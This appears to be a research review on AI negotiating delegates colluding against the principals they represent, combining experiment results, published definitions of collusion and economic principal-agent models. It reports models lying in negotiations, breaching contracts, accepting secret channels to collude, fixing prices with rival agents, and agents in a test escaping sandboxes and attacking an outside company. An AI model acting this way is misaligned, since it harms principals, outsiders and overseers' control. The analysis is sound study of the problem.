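A more capable model doesn't win against every opponent. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-5.2 got a larger share of the profit than the weaker GPT-5-mini whether it was buying or selling. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, also a top model, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to leading models from other companies.

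The delegates also divided profits more equally than theory predicts. When waiting hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's predicted share of the profit was about 13%, but AI buyers got 40%. When waiting hurt the seller more, buyers got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. In both cases, the delegate in the stronger position settled for less than its equilibrium share. This could look like favouritism towards the other side, but the delegates received nothing for it.

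Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 had an advantage over people when only the price was at stake. In a property sale against trained students, it took 60% of the gain. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 54%, which wasn't significantly different from an even split. Models also tended to lie more when negotiating only over price. According to an AI judge, o4-mini-high lied in 47% of price-only negotiations and 6% of negotiations with several issues. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly larger shares.

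Even when a contract benefits both sides, delegates can carry it out in a way that benefits one at the other's expense. Sajja and colleagues gave their models ready-made catering contracts and opponents that kept their promises for as long as the model did. The models broke the contracts first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when acting as the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. This helped its own principal and hurt the other, which is nearly the opposite of colluding. Forbidding breaches, or telling the models they would deal with the same partner again, substantially reduced them.

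### What delegates know about their principals

Most of these tests give the delegate exact figures for what each term is worth to its principal, which real principals rarely supply. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their delegates then tried to get them a book they would enjoy.

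Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare the ranking with the delegate's guess. The delegate put a pair of books in the same order as the person 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good after such a short conversation, but concluded that the market fell short mostly because delegates lacked information about their principals, rather than because they traded badly. It also re-ran the markets dozens of times and found, as in Project Deal, that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

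Researchers miss these lost gains when they score a deal by the preferences the delegate received. Suppose early delivery is worth 30 to the clinic, but the clinic's delegate believes it is worth only 5. Early delivery would leave the supplier 10 worse off, so the delegates will sensibly keep the late date, and no missed trade will appear in their records. Yet each principal would have gained 10 if the delegates had made the trade.

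### Poor deals as evidence of collusion

None of these experiments rewarded delegates or their operators for a deal that hurt the principals. The nearest thing to a side benefit was in Project Deal, where one employee told Claude to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The employee had authorised the purchase, so nobody was cheated.

The experiments therefore can't show whether delegates would collude if they stood to gain from it. But they do show how often delegates reach poor deals without a motive to collude, which affects how suspicious a principal should be of a poor deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the frontier in about 79% of its AgenticPay deals. Even if colluding delegates missed it every time, a missed frontier would multiply the odds of collusion by only about 1.3 (1 / 0.79). A 1% chance of collusion would rise to less than 1.3%.

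A deal below a principal's floor can be much stronger evidence, depending on the model and the task. By the same calculation, such a deal would multiply the odds by up to 2.8 for GPT-4o-mini in the supply-chain study and by up to 6.6 for the models in the catering negotiations. The most capable models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* made no such deals in 720 negotiations between copies of the same model. If one of them accepted a loss on a similar contract, an innocent mistake would be a much less convincing explanation.

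A deal on the efficient frontier doesn't rule out collusion. A lopsided deal can be efficient, and delegates could collude by choosing its price. An experiment could test for this by offering the delegates a side benefit in some negotiations but not others, keeping everything else the same, and comparing what the principals received.

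## What makes an agreement between delegates collusion against principals

To interpret an experiment like that, researchers would first have to decide which deals count as collusion. Delegates coordinate to reach both the traded deal and the fee deal, so coordination alone doesn't make a deal collusive. Several research groups have defined collusion between AI agents, but mostly for markets, games or shared tasks rather than bargaining on someone else's behalf.

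### Existing definitions

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by comparing the agents' behaviour with a baseline. The behaviour is weakly collusive if every colluder (there must be at least two) does better than under the baseline and every victim does worse. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both the behaviour and the baseline are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own conduct.

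*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as secret coordination between agents that departs from the system designer's intended rules and benefits the agents at others' expense. The coordination can be explicit, as when agents send each other messages, or tacit, as when they adapt to each other's behaviour without communicating directly.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, study agents that are supposed to work together on one task. If *F* measures how well the agents achieve the intended objective, a group of two or more colludes when

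*F*(normal result) − *F*(actual result) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is a threshold above zero. The normal result is what the agents would produce without collusion, because the best possible result is often unknown.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) count behavior as collusion only if the agents communicate and then take harmful actions because of what they communicated. Communication can pass through intermediaries, and observing another agent's earlier actions also counts. Proving the causal link would require rerunning the interaction without particular messages, so in practice they accept a correlation between the communication and the harmful actions.

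| Definition | Must the colluders benefit? | Who or what must suffer? | Is secrecy required? | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxabbott and colleagues | Yes, every one of them | Every victim | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Yes | Others in the system | Yes | Yes, an aim of subverting the system's goals |
| Nakamura and colleagues | No | The intended objective | No | Not in the formula |
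| Rose and colleagues | No | Other agents or outside parties | No | No |

### Secrecy

Suppose the delegates write the fee deal's payments to their operators into the contract, where anyone can read them. The contract binds the clinic and the supplier as soon as the delegates sign it, so each principal still ends up below its floor. A definition that requires secrecy wouldn't count this deal as collusion, even though hiding the payments wouldn't have made the principals any poorer. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore leave secrecy out of their definition.

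A secret exchange can also help both principals. Suppose the clinic tells its delegate to keep all its preferences confidential, but the delegate privately tells the supplier's delegate that delivery matters more than the warranty. They reach the traded deal instead of the plain one, and both principals gain. The clinic's delegate has broken an instruction and breached the duty to keep a principal's confidences, which *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* takes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law. The clinic may want to replace the delegate, but the delegate hasn't colluded against it.

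Secrecy is better treated as a warning sign than as proof of collusion. When Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a private channel, most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to collude on it without being told to. But one private message quoted in the paper only suggested that two agents take different tasks to avoid duplicating work.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that agents who planned to collude in their messages often went on to choose harmless actions, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". If the clinic's and supplier's delegates plan the fee deal but sign the traded deal, they have attempted collusion. Their principals have good reason to stop trusting them, but no one has a loss to recover.

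### Whether the delegates must gain

Human colluders usually want money. It is less clear what an AI delegate could want, and researchers disagree about whether it needs to want anything to collude.

Foxabbott and colleagues' definition requires each colluder to have a utility, a number that measures how well things go for it. Rose and colleagues object that language models may not have coherent utilities, and that assigning them utilities brings intent back into a definition that was meant to do without it. Their example is a 2026 incident in which AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their isolated environments, set up their own communication channels and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the agents was worse off, and none was clearly better off except by the goals OpenAI had set for the test. Rose and colleagues think the harm to Hugging Face was what mattered.

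Nakamura and colleagues take a middle position. They describe an agent as if it gave some weight, λ, to a hidden objective and the rest, 1 − λ, to the intended one. A fully cooperative agent has a λ of 0, and one that ignores its assigned task has a λ of 1. Auditors use λ to describe how far the agent's behaviour has drifted, whether because of its instructions, its training or another agent's persuasion. The agent doesn't calculate λ itself.

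Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested how much an agent's willingness to collude depends on the goal it is given. They offered AI players in two four-player games a secret channel or secret strategic hints to share with one partner, and told them this would be unfair to the others. Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. When the instructions to maximise survival and points were removed, all seven of the openly available models that had accepted before still accepted every time. GPT-4.1 still always took the channel, but it accepted the hints only 14% of the time, down from 100%.

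An explicit instruction to win therefore makes some models more willing to collude, but many collude without one. The games still had scores and the players weren't representing anyone, so the experiment doesn't show that delegates would betray a principal when they had nothing to gain. The wording of the offer also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the channel when the offer called it unfair and always accepted it when the wording was neutral.

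Collusion could hurt the clinic and the supplier without benefiting anyone. Suppose both delegates notice that the long warranty costs more than it is worth, but agree to leave it in so that they can finish sooner. The resulting padded deal leaves the clinic 7 worse off and the supplier 3 worse off than the traded deal would, and neither operator earns anything. Finishing sooner could be counted as the delegates' benefit, but if anything they aim for counts, requiring colluders to benefit excludes almost nothing.

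Collusion also doesn't require the delegate to gain. In the fee deal, the operators receive the money, and the software that negotiated it may have no stake in the outcome. A payment like this is strong evidence of what went wrong, but collusion can happen without one.

### Similar habits

Two delegates can also settle on bad terms without any understanding between them. If the same model represents both the clinic and the supplier, and it tends to add an unnecessarily long warranty to every equipment contract, their deal will include one even if neither delegate pays attention to what the other is doing.

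Economists have found both real coordination and coincidence among trading programs. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated traders that learned by trial and error, and found that they could earn more than they would under competition, without agreement, communication or intent. When markets had little random noise, each program learned to hold back because aggressive trading would set off retaliation by the others. When markets had a lot of noise, the programs all held back because they shared a learning flaw that made them give up on aggressive strategies too readily after poor results. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, calls the retaliation case "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity".

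Only the retaliation case is coordination, because each program's conduct depends on how it expects the others to respond. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites the economist Joseph Harrington, who similarly argues that collusion should be identified by strategies of reward and punishment rather than by high prices. The law is generally narrower and requires an agreement. In one American case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement. By contrast, *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple pricing software can push prices above the competitive level without threats or punishments.

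Delegates built on the same model are harder to classify. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites Cao and Hu's finding that sellers who share an AI model can end up with above-competitive prices because the shared model makes their prices move together. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) say the main difficulty in monitoring AI agents is telling coordination from correlation, because shared training data can make independent agents look as if they are working together.

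A useful test is whether a delegate would have behaved the same way towards an unrelated opponent. If the clinic's delegate accepts long warranties from everyone, it is consistently bargaining badly, but if it accepts them only from delegates with the same operator, and they do the same in return, they are coordinating. This is true even if the operator arranged it in advance and the delegates never discuss it.

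### Principals and outsiders

In price fixing, the victims are usually people whom the colluding delegates don't represent. If the delegates of three sellers agree to charge more, the sellers may be pleased, but the buyers pay the higher price. The buyers are outsiders to that agreement, even if they have delegates of their own.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this kind with 13 models from 2025. Three AI buyers and three AI sellers took part in an eight-round auction. They submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between its bid and asking price. Every agent's goal was to maximise its total profit. The agents could message each other privately, but their instructions didn't suggest using the messages to coordinate, and they were free to stay silent.

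Sellers often used the messages to set minimum prices or take turns winning the best trades. OpenAI's o3 model scored each agent's conduct from the records for illegality, on a scale from 0 to 10. Grok 4 received a 7 or higher in 75% of its games, o3 itself in 51%, and Grok 3 Beta, the lowest, in 19%.

These scores measure what the agents wrote rather than how much anyone lost, and they sometimes treat bargaining as collusion. When sellers couldn't message each other, a Claude Opus 4 seller arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. The judge gave this 9 out of 10. The arrangement may have shut out rival traders, but agreeing on a price is also what the clinic and supplier sent their delegates to do.

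*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) also measured prices and profits. Five AI sellers who valued each lot of metal at $80 traded with five AI buyers who valued it at $100, over 30 rounds. The competitive price was $90. The sellers could message each other in ten of the twenty sessions.

| | Sellers could message | Sellers couldn't message |
|---|---|---|
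| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| Sellers' total profit | $450.60 | $612.82 |

With messages, the sellers coordinated significantly more and asked for higher prices, but they earned less in total. Each sale brought in more on average, so they must have sold fewer lots, roughly 43 per session with messages and 79 without, as calculated from the averages. The uncertainty ranges for profit overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that price fixing helped the sellers. When Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the sellers' chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor margins, the average price rose to $96.26, but total profit was only $377.81.

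If the fall in profit was real, these delegates failed the companies they represented as well as harming the buyers. But they weren't colluding against those companies, because they were trying to make money for them. The same applies to a delegate whose price fixing gets its principal fined. Idowu and colleagues note that the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 for a long-running cartel. A company whose delegate joined a cartel without permission could complain that the delegate had exceeded its authority and exposed the company to a penalty, even if the delegate was only pursuing the company's profits.

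More recent models also coordinate on prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by the testing company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. The model later noted privately that its price coordination had worked. Such an arrangement would benefit the business the agent was running at customers' expense.

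Bazerman calls gains of this kind "parasitic value creation", because the negotiators benefit by taking value from people outside the negotiation. The Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking* illustrates the idea with Merck's sale of two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation. Merck continued to manufacture the drugs, and Ovation then raised their prices at least tenfold. Both companies profited, and Merck avoided the bad publicity of raising the prices itself.

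Outsiders' losses are easy to overlook. In an experiment modelled on the Merck sale, Bazerman and colleagues found that people were more forgiving of a price increase that followed a sale than of a smaller, direct one. People who compared the two cases did see the indirect increase as an ethical problem. Bazerman suggests asking whether a deal creates net value for society, which is a stricter test than whether it benefits both principals. A deal in which a clinic and a supplier inflate an invoice for an insurer to pay could benefit both of them and still fail this test.

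Collusion against principals and harm to outsiders therefore need separate checks, because a deal can pass one and fail the other. Delegates who are completely loyal to their principals may be the most effective at exploiting outsiders.

### When one principal loses and when both do

The fee deal hurts both principals, cutting their combined surplus from 30 under the plain deal to 12. Of the 18 they lose, 8 goes to the operators and 10 is wasted on the long warranty. Either principal would have reason to complain, and they could compare what they know.

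In the sell-out deal, the clinic pays 121 for the machine instead of the 105 it would have paid in the traded deal, so it loses 16 and the supplier gains 16. The supplier's delegate has been loyal. If there was collusion, only the clinic's delegate betrayed its principal, perhaps because its operator hoped to win the supplier's future business. Collusion against a principal therefore requires at least two delegates, but only one of them has to be disloyal.

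A measure based on the principals' combined result can miss harm to one of them. Suppose an auditor applies Nakamura and colleagues' formula, taking total surplus as the intended objective and the traded deal as the normal result. The fee deal lowers total surplus by 38, from 50 to 12. The sell-out deal leaves it at 50, although the clinic would have done better to walk away. Nakamura and colleagues designed the formula for agents that share one objective. The two sides of a negotiation don't, so an auditor has to look at each principal's result separately.

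The sell-out price doesn't show that the clinic's delegate was disloyal. The table lists no payment to either operator, and weak models sometimes accept losing contracts by mistake. The clinic needs to know why its delegate agreed to 121.

### A working definition

Delegates collude against a principal when three things are true:

- **Coordination.** Each delegate's conduct depends on what the other does or is expected to do. They may communicate through messages or by responding to each other's past behaviour, as in Rose and colleagues' definition.
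- **Loss to a principal.** At least one principal does worse than it would have done with an equally skilled delegate bargaining only for that principal. This narrows Foxabbott and colleagues' idea of a victim to the people the delegates represent.
- **An explanation other than the principals' interests.** The delegates agreed to the terms because of something else, such as a payment to an operator, a hidden objective or a wish to finish early. This condition comes from the duty of loyalty in agency law, and it replaces the requirements that colluders benefit or intend harm.

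The combination is a proposal that none of these sources uses as a whole. It excludes the secret exchange that led to the traded deal, because neither principal lost anything, and the shared habit of adding warranties, because the delegates did not coordinate. It also excludes price fixing meant to benefit the delegates' own principals.

The condition about explanation is the easiest to challenge. The clinic can't inspect its delegate to learn why it accepted a price, and an operator that earns a commission has an incentive to call a bad deal a mistake. Critics could argue that a large enough loss should count as collusion, whatever the reason for it. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) makes a related argument about pricing software, which can raise prices without the open communication used to identify collusion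 under competition law. It recommends judging algorithms by their results or by how they work, for example with statistical tests on data from real use.

A loss may well justify an investigation, or even compensation, but incompetence and disloyalty need different remedies, and a principal that can't tell them apart may choose the wrong one. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental, which weakened the user's position without any apparent benefit to the model. The paper proposes training delegates against a fixed AI opponent and scoring them partly on how much the opponent can infer. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes other failures that require no understanding with the other side, such as giving way on price under pressure, or keeping a fact out of the conversation and then conceding it in a written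 document.

This kind of training could help if the clinic's delegate paid 121 because it had revealed the clinic's limit. But if the delegate paid that much because its operator wanted the supplier's business, a better-trained negotiator would have the same reason to overpay. The clinic would then need to change operators or make sure that its operator couldn't profit from the supplier.

Treating every loss as collusion would also lead to remedies that make honest bargaining worse. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties for coordination could discourage legitimate cooperation between agents. Some lawmakers have proposed banning all communication between pricing algorithms. A similar rule for the clinic's and supplier's delegates would prevent them from arranging the fee deal by message, but also from telling each other that delivery matters more than the warranty.

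## When cooperation between agents helps the people they act for

Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether an employer should want its staff to make private deals with each other. Most of their models have one employer, called the principal, and two people working for it, so there is no conflict between a buyer and a seller. These models still help explain when a side agreement, one the principal didn't ask for, costs the principal money and when it saves money.

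### A supervisor with a reason to keep quiet

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a factory where a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample for faults. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived, so the worker's pay can't depend directly on their quality. If the engineer is honest, the owner can solve this cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed salary, which removes any reason to lie, and paying the worker less for every fault the engineer reports.

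Suppose the worker loses $50 per fault and the engineer finds five. The worker would rather pay the engineer $100 to report none than lose $250, and the engineer, whose salary is the same either way, gains $100. If the two can agree on this in advance, the worker has no reason to be careful. Changing the engineer's pay doesn't help, because the pair can share whatever the owner pays them in total. Tirole concludes that the owner would do better not to hire the engineer.

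This result is extreme because the owner learns about quality only from the engineer. If customers returned faulty parts, for example, the owner could tie the engineer's salary to the number of returns.

Tirole expects most hidden payments to take forms other than cash, because cash payments would be easy to use as evidence. Workers might avoid strikes and complaints that would embarrass their foreman, or a defence contractor might later hire the official who oversaw its work. The government may well notice the new job, but the contractor can always say it hired the official for their talent. Tirole's evidence is informal and relies heavily on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French public organisations usually sided with their staff.

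Promises of this kind are easier to keep when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Tirole uses this to explain why organisations move managers between jobs, pay outside consultants and follow rules that leave supervisors little discretion. Delegates from the same two operators might meet thousands of times, which would give the operators many chances to return a favour.

### Collusion-proof contracts

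Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, summarises a different version of the model, which Tirole published in 1986. The worker privately knows how productive they are and how hard they are working. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of the worker's productivity and can hide it, but can't invent any. The principal can offer a collusion-proof contract, which sets pay so that the supervisor and worker gain nothing by hiding the evidence.

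Suppose a worker earns 20 extra for a hard job. When the job is easy, the worker can claim it was hard and keep the 20 unless the supervisor proves otherwise, which is possible a quarter of the time. If the supervisor earns a flat 30, the worker can offer them up to 20 to withhold the proof. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor a reward of 20 for the proof, since the worker can't profitably offer more. Cutting the supervisor's basic salary to 25 keeps their average pay at 30.

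The supervisor now earns 45 when there is proof and 25 when there isn't. A supervisor who dislikes this uncertainty will want a higher average salary, which the principal has to pay. *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion* (Faure-Grimaud et al., 2005) found that the cost of preventing collusion rises steadily with the supervisor's dislike of risk. The principal could instead reduce the extra pay for hard jobs, so that the worker has less to hide, but this would also weaken the worker's incentives. Tirole suggests this is one reason real incentive schemes are weaker than economic theory would otherwise predict.

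The possibility of collusion can therefore cost the principal money even if nobody pays a bribe. An auditor who looked only for hidden payments would miss this cost.

How much the principal loses to collusion depends on the setting. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) found that when a supervisor monitors a worker's effort, possible collusion between them costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report consists of hard evidence. In *Consulting collusive experts*, Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2020) considered an expert who knows something about a contractor's costs and can collude with the contractor before either agrees to work for the principal. They found that consulting the expert is usually still worthwhile, but that letting the expert hire the contractor is worse than having no expert, because the expert adds a profit margin on top of the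 contractor's.

Mookherjee and colleagues also found that the principal does worse if the expert cares about the contractor's welfare. If these results carry over to AI, a clinic that uses a second system to check its delegate should contract with each directly and avoid a checker that tends to favour the delegate.

### When agents know more than their principal

Agents who know more than their principal can also use that knowledge to help the principal. *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian, 1989) discusses the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent to groups of about five people who guaranteed each other's loans. Neighbours knew who was reliable, which would have been expensive for a bank to find out. They helped one another recover from setbacks and pressed one another to repay. The bank recovered 98% of its loans, compared with 30% to 40% for conventional lenders.

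A group can also use the same knowledge to exploit the bank. In one of Varian's models, the bank interviews one member of a group and lends to everyone if that person is a good risk. Good borrowers can turn a loan of 1 into *V*, while a bad borrower's project produces nothing. Suppose four good borrowers could admit a bad one, who offers to split the resulting loan among them as a bribe. They refuse only if *V* is greater than 2. If the bank instead lends to one member at a time and stops when someone fails to repay, they refuse as long as *V* is above about 1.33. The bank can therefore make honest screening more attractive without knowing any more about the borrowers.

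Varian finds that insurance between agents can also hurt or help the principal, depending on which events the principal observes. If the agents can insure each other only against events the principal also observes, the principal is worse off, because it could have offered the same insurance itself and had chosen not to. If they can insure against events that only they observe, the principal gains, because the agents face less risk and will stay for less pay.

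Itoh asks when side agreements about effort help an employer. Two workers, A and B, each have their own task, and each result is the worker's effort plus some random noise. The employer sees the results but not the effort. Both workers dislike effort and uncertain pay. Worker A's pay is

*α*₀ + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂,

where *x*₁ is A's result, *x*₂ is B's result, and the employer chooses the three *α* values.

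If the workers also see only the results, their side agreements can't be about effort, so they can only insure each other. The employer tied their pay to results to motivate them, and the insurance would weaken that incentive. In this case, Itoh finds that side agreements never help the employer.

If two workers can see how hard each other is working, they can agree to work hard and check whether both do. According to Itoh, *Regulating trade among agents* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1990) shows that such agreements help the employer when the noise in the two workers' results is only weakly correlated.

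### Why the correlation matters

Suppose the employer pays each worker the full value of their own result, so *α*₁ is 1 and *α*₂ is 0. Each worker then bears all the risk in that result. The employer could instead pay each worker half of both results. Workers acting separately would then work less hard, since each would receive only half the benefit of their own effort. But workers who can monitor each other will agree on the effort that is best for the pair, and together they still receive the full value. They work just as hard as before, and their pay is less risky because one worker's good luck can offset the other's bad luck. The employer therefore needs to pay them less compensation for risk.

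Sharing results works less well if the same events affect both workers. If bad weather ruins both results, sharing them protects neither worker. Strong correlation also makes it more useful for the employer to pay each worker according to how well they do compared with the other. If the results are equally noisy and have a correlation of *ρ*, the best comparison has *α*₂ = −*ρ* when *α*₁ = 1. This removes much of the shared luck from the workers' pay.

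Paying workers by comparing their output doesn't work when they can make side agreements. An extra unit of A's output raises A's pay by 1 but lowers B's by *ρ*, so the pair gains only 1 − *ρ*. If the correlation is perfect (*ρ* = 1), they gain nothing by working and will agree to slack off.

For two identical workers, we can use Itoh's formulas to calculate when comparisons become better than sharing. If the noise in each result has variance *σ*², the variance of each worker's pay is *σ*²(1 − *ρ*²) with comparisons and *σ*²(1 + *ρ*)/2 with sharing. The table gives these variances as multiples of *σ*², with the same incentive to work in both schemes.

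| Correlation | Comparison, no side agreements | Sharing, with side agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The employer prefers whichever scheme exposes the workers to less risk, so side agreements help if the correlation is below 0.5. The threshold changes if the workers differ in their costs or attitudes to risk.

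AI delegates may not dislike risk or effort, so we can infer little about them from the 0.5 threshold. The point about information is more general. Agents can improve on what their principal could arrange alone only if they know something the principal doesn't, or can act on something the principal can't write into a contract.

### What the principal could have done instead

Itoh's result also depends on comparing side agreements with the best ordinary incentive contract without them. But if the workers can see each other's effort, the employer could ask each of them to report on the other. In theory, a well-designed reporting scheme would give the employer the best possible result as long as the workers didn't collude, so side agreements could not improve on it.

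Itoh replies that effort is often hard to describe precisely enough for a contract, but colleagues can hold each other to an informal understanding. Workers who can make side agreements would also coordinate their reports, which would defeat the reporting scheme. Itoh assumes that workers always keep their private promises, and acknowledges that this is extreme, but no more extreme than assuming they never keep promises a court wouldn't enforce.

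The benefit of the secret exchange that led to the traded deal also depends on what it is compared with. The clinic gains 10 relative to total confidentiality, but nothing relative to an instruction that let the delegate reveal the order of the clinic's priorities. A principal that learns of a helpful side agreement may therefore do better to authorise that kind of exchange in future than to let its delegate decide when to disobey.

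### Delegation games

A model with one principal can't show what happens when a deal helps one delegate's principal and hurts the other's. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies cases in which each principal has its own delegate and only the delegates can act. A delegation game lists the actions the delegates can take and how much each delegate and each principal values every possible outcome.

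In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. Each car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both take the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If each car maximizes its own score, both take the motorway and they score 6 in total. They would score 8 by taking different roads, whichever car takes the motorway. But their passengers care which car takes which road, because one arrangement is worth 10 to them in total and the other only 6. Cars that cooperate to get the highest total score could therefore still choose the arrangement that is worse for their passengers.

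Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each running from 0 to 1, to separate the things that can go wrong.

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | A delegate's preferences and its principal's | They have identical preferences |
| Individual capability (IC) | What a delegate achieves by its own standards and the best and worst it could achieve, given what the others do | It always makes its best response |
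| Collective alignment (CA) | Each delegate's preferences and the delegates' combined welfare | All the delegates want the same thing |
| Collective capability (CC) | The delegates' combined welfare and what they would reach without cooperating | They lose nothing by failing to cooperate |

Individual alignment (IA) is 1 minus half the distance between the delegate's values and the principal's, after both are put on a common scale by subtracting a constant from each and dividing by a measure of how strongly the values vary. Opposite preferences score 0. In the car example, the first car scores 1/3 because its passenger prefers the beachfront, and the second scores 5/6.

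A delegate's individual capability is 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the share of the gap between its worst and best responses that it may fail to capture. Collective alignment is 1 minus the average distance between each delegate's preferences and the group's combined welfare, with more weight on delegates that have stronger preferences.

Collective capability needs three reference points for the delegates' average welfare. Let *w*⁺ be the highest possible average and *w*₀ the worst Nash equilibrium. Let *w*₁ be the worst they might reach if each also makes mistakes of the size its individual capability allows. Delegates with a collective capability of CC achieve at least

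*w*₁ + CC × (*w*⁺ − *w*₀).

The cars' total payoff is 6 in equilibrium and 8 at best. If they make no individual mistakes, a collective capability of 0.5 therefore guarantees them a total of at least 7. The measure covers any means of cooperating, including messages, promises and shared norms.

### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare, *W*, can fall below the highest possible average, *W*⁺. For *n* principals,

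*W*⁺ − *W* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *M*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*w*₀ − *w*₁) + (1 − CC)(*w*⁺ − *w*₀)] + *R*.

The first term is the possible loss from disloyalty. It is larger when principals have stronger preferences, which *M*ᵢ measures. The constant *K* depends on how one measures distance. The square brackets contain the possible losses from individual mistakes and from failing to cooperate, and *r* converts them from the delegates' scale to the principals'. The remainder, *R*, allows for delegates that give their principals' interests different weights. It can be set to zero if the weights match or if all the delegates want the same thing.

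For the clinic and supplier, the best average surplus is 25, which the traded deal achieves. Consider two loyal delegates that make no individual mistakes but can choose to be open or guarded about their principals' figures. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both stay guarded unless they find a way to cooperate, and they reach the plain deal with an average surplus of 15. Because they are perfectly aligned and use the same scale as their principals, the theorem reduces to

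loss ≤ (1 − CC) × (25 − 15).

If the agents cannot cooperate, the principals can lose at most 10 each on average, which is exactly what they lose under the plain deal. If CC were 0.5, the limit would be 5.

Skill at cooperating helps the principals only as far as the delegates are loyal. Suppose the delegates cooperate perfectly but care only about payments to their operators. They choose the fee deal, which leaves each principal with 6, a loss of 19. If they had been worse at cooperating, they might have failed to arrange the fees and settled for the plain deal, in which the principals would have lost only 10.

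However, even slight loyalty to the principals could make a large difference. Delegates that care only about fees have no reason to remove the wasteful long warranty from the fee deal. If fees were capped at 4 on each side, delegates that cared even slightly about their principals would choose the traded deal and take the same fees from it. Each principal would then lose only 4 and keep 21.

On the distance measure from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, the fee-seeking delegates' individual alignment across the six deals is about 0.11 for the clinic's delegate and about 0.08 for the supplier's. Both scores are very low, since a delegate whose preferences were uncorrelated with its principal's would score 0.29. But the theorem isn't much use in this case, because its disloyalty term alone allows an average loss of about 82, while the principals lose only 19 in the worst of the six deals.

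Sourbut and colleagues tested the theorem on randomly generated games, changing one measure at a time. The principals' welfare rose with each measure, and in games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability. The limits were looser in larger games and when the other measures were low. The players were simulated and had assigned preferences, so the tests check the mathematics but don't show how real AI delegates behave.

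Collective alignment also affects how close the principals can come to getting everything they want. Of the six deals, the clinic's favourite gives the clinic 25 and the supplier's favourite gives the supplier 41, an average of 33. No single deal gives both of them those amounts, and the highest average any deal reaches is 25. The gap of 8 comes from their conflict over price, which even perfect delegates can't remove.

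### Why perfect scores don't guarantee the best deal

Sourbut and colleagues prove that if both delegates score 1 for individual alignment and individual capability, and have perfect collective capability, the outcome will be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative dominates it. A dominating alternative would give the delegates a higher combined score, so they would have chosen it.

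The proof doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal outcome the delegates will choose. An aligned delegate must have the same preferences as its principal, but it can measure them on a different scale. Suppose the clinic's delegate counts each unit of the clinic's surplus as 1 point, and the supplier's delegate counts each unit of the supplier's surplus as 2. Both are still perfectly aligned. The traded deal earns them 25 + 50 = 75 points, while the sell-out deal earns them 9 + 82 = 91. If they choose among the six deals by total points, they pick the sell-out, although it leaves the clinic below its floor of 10.

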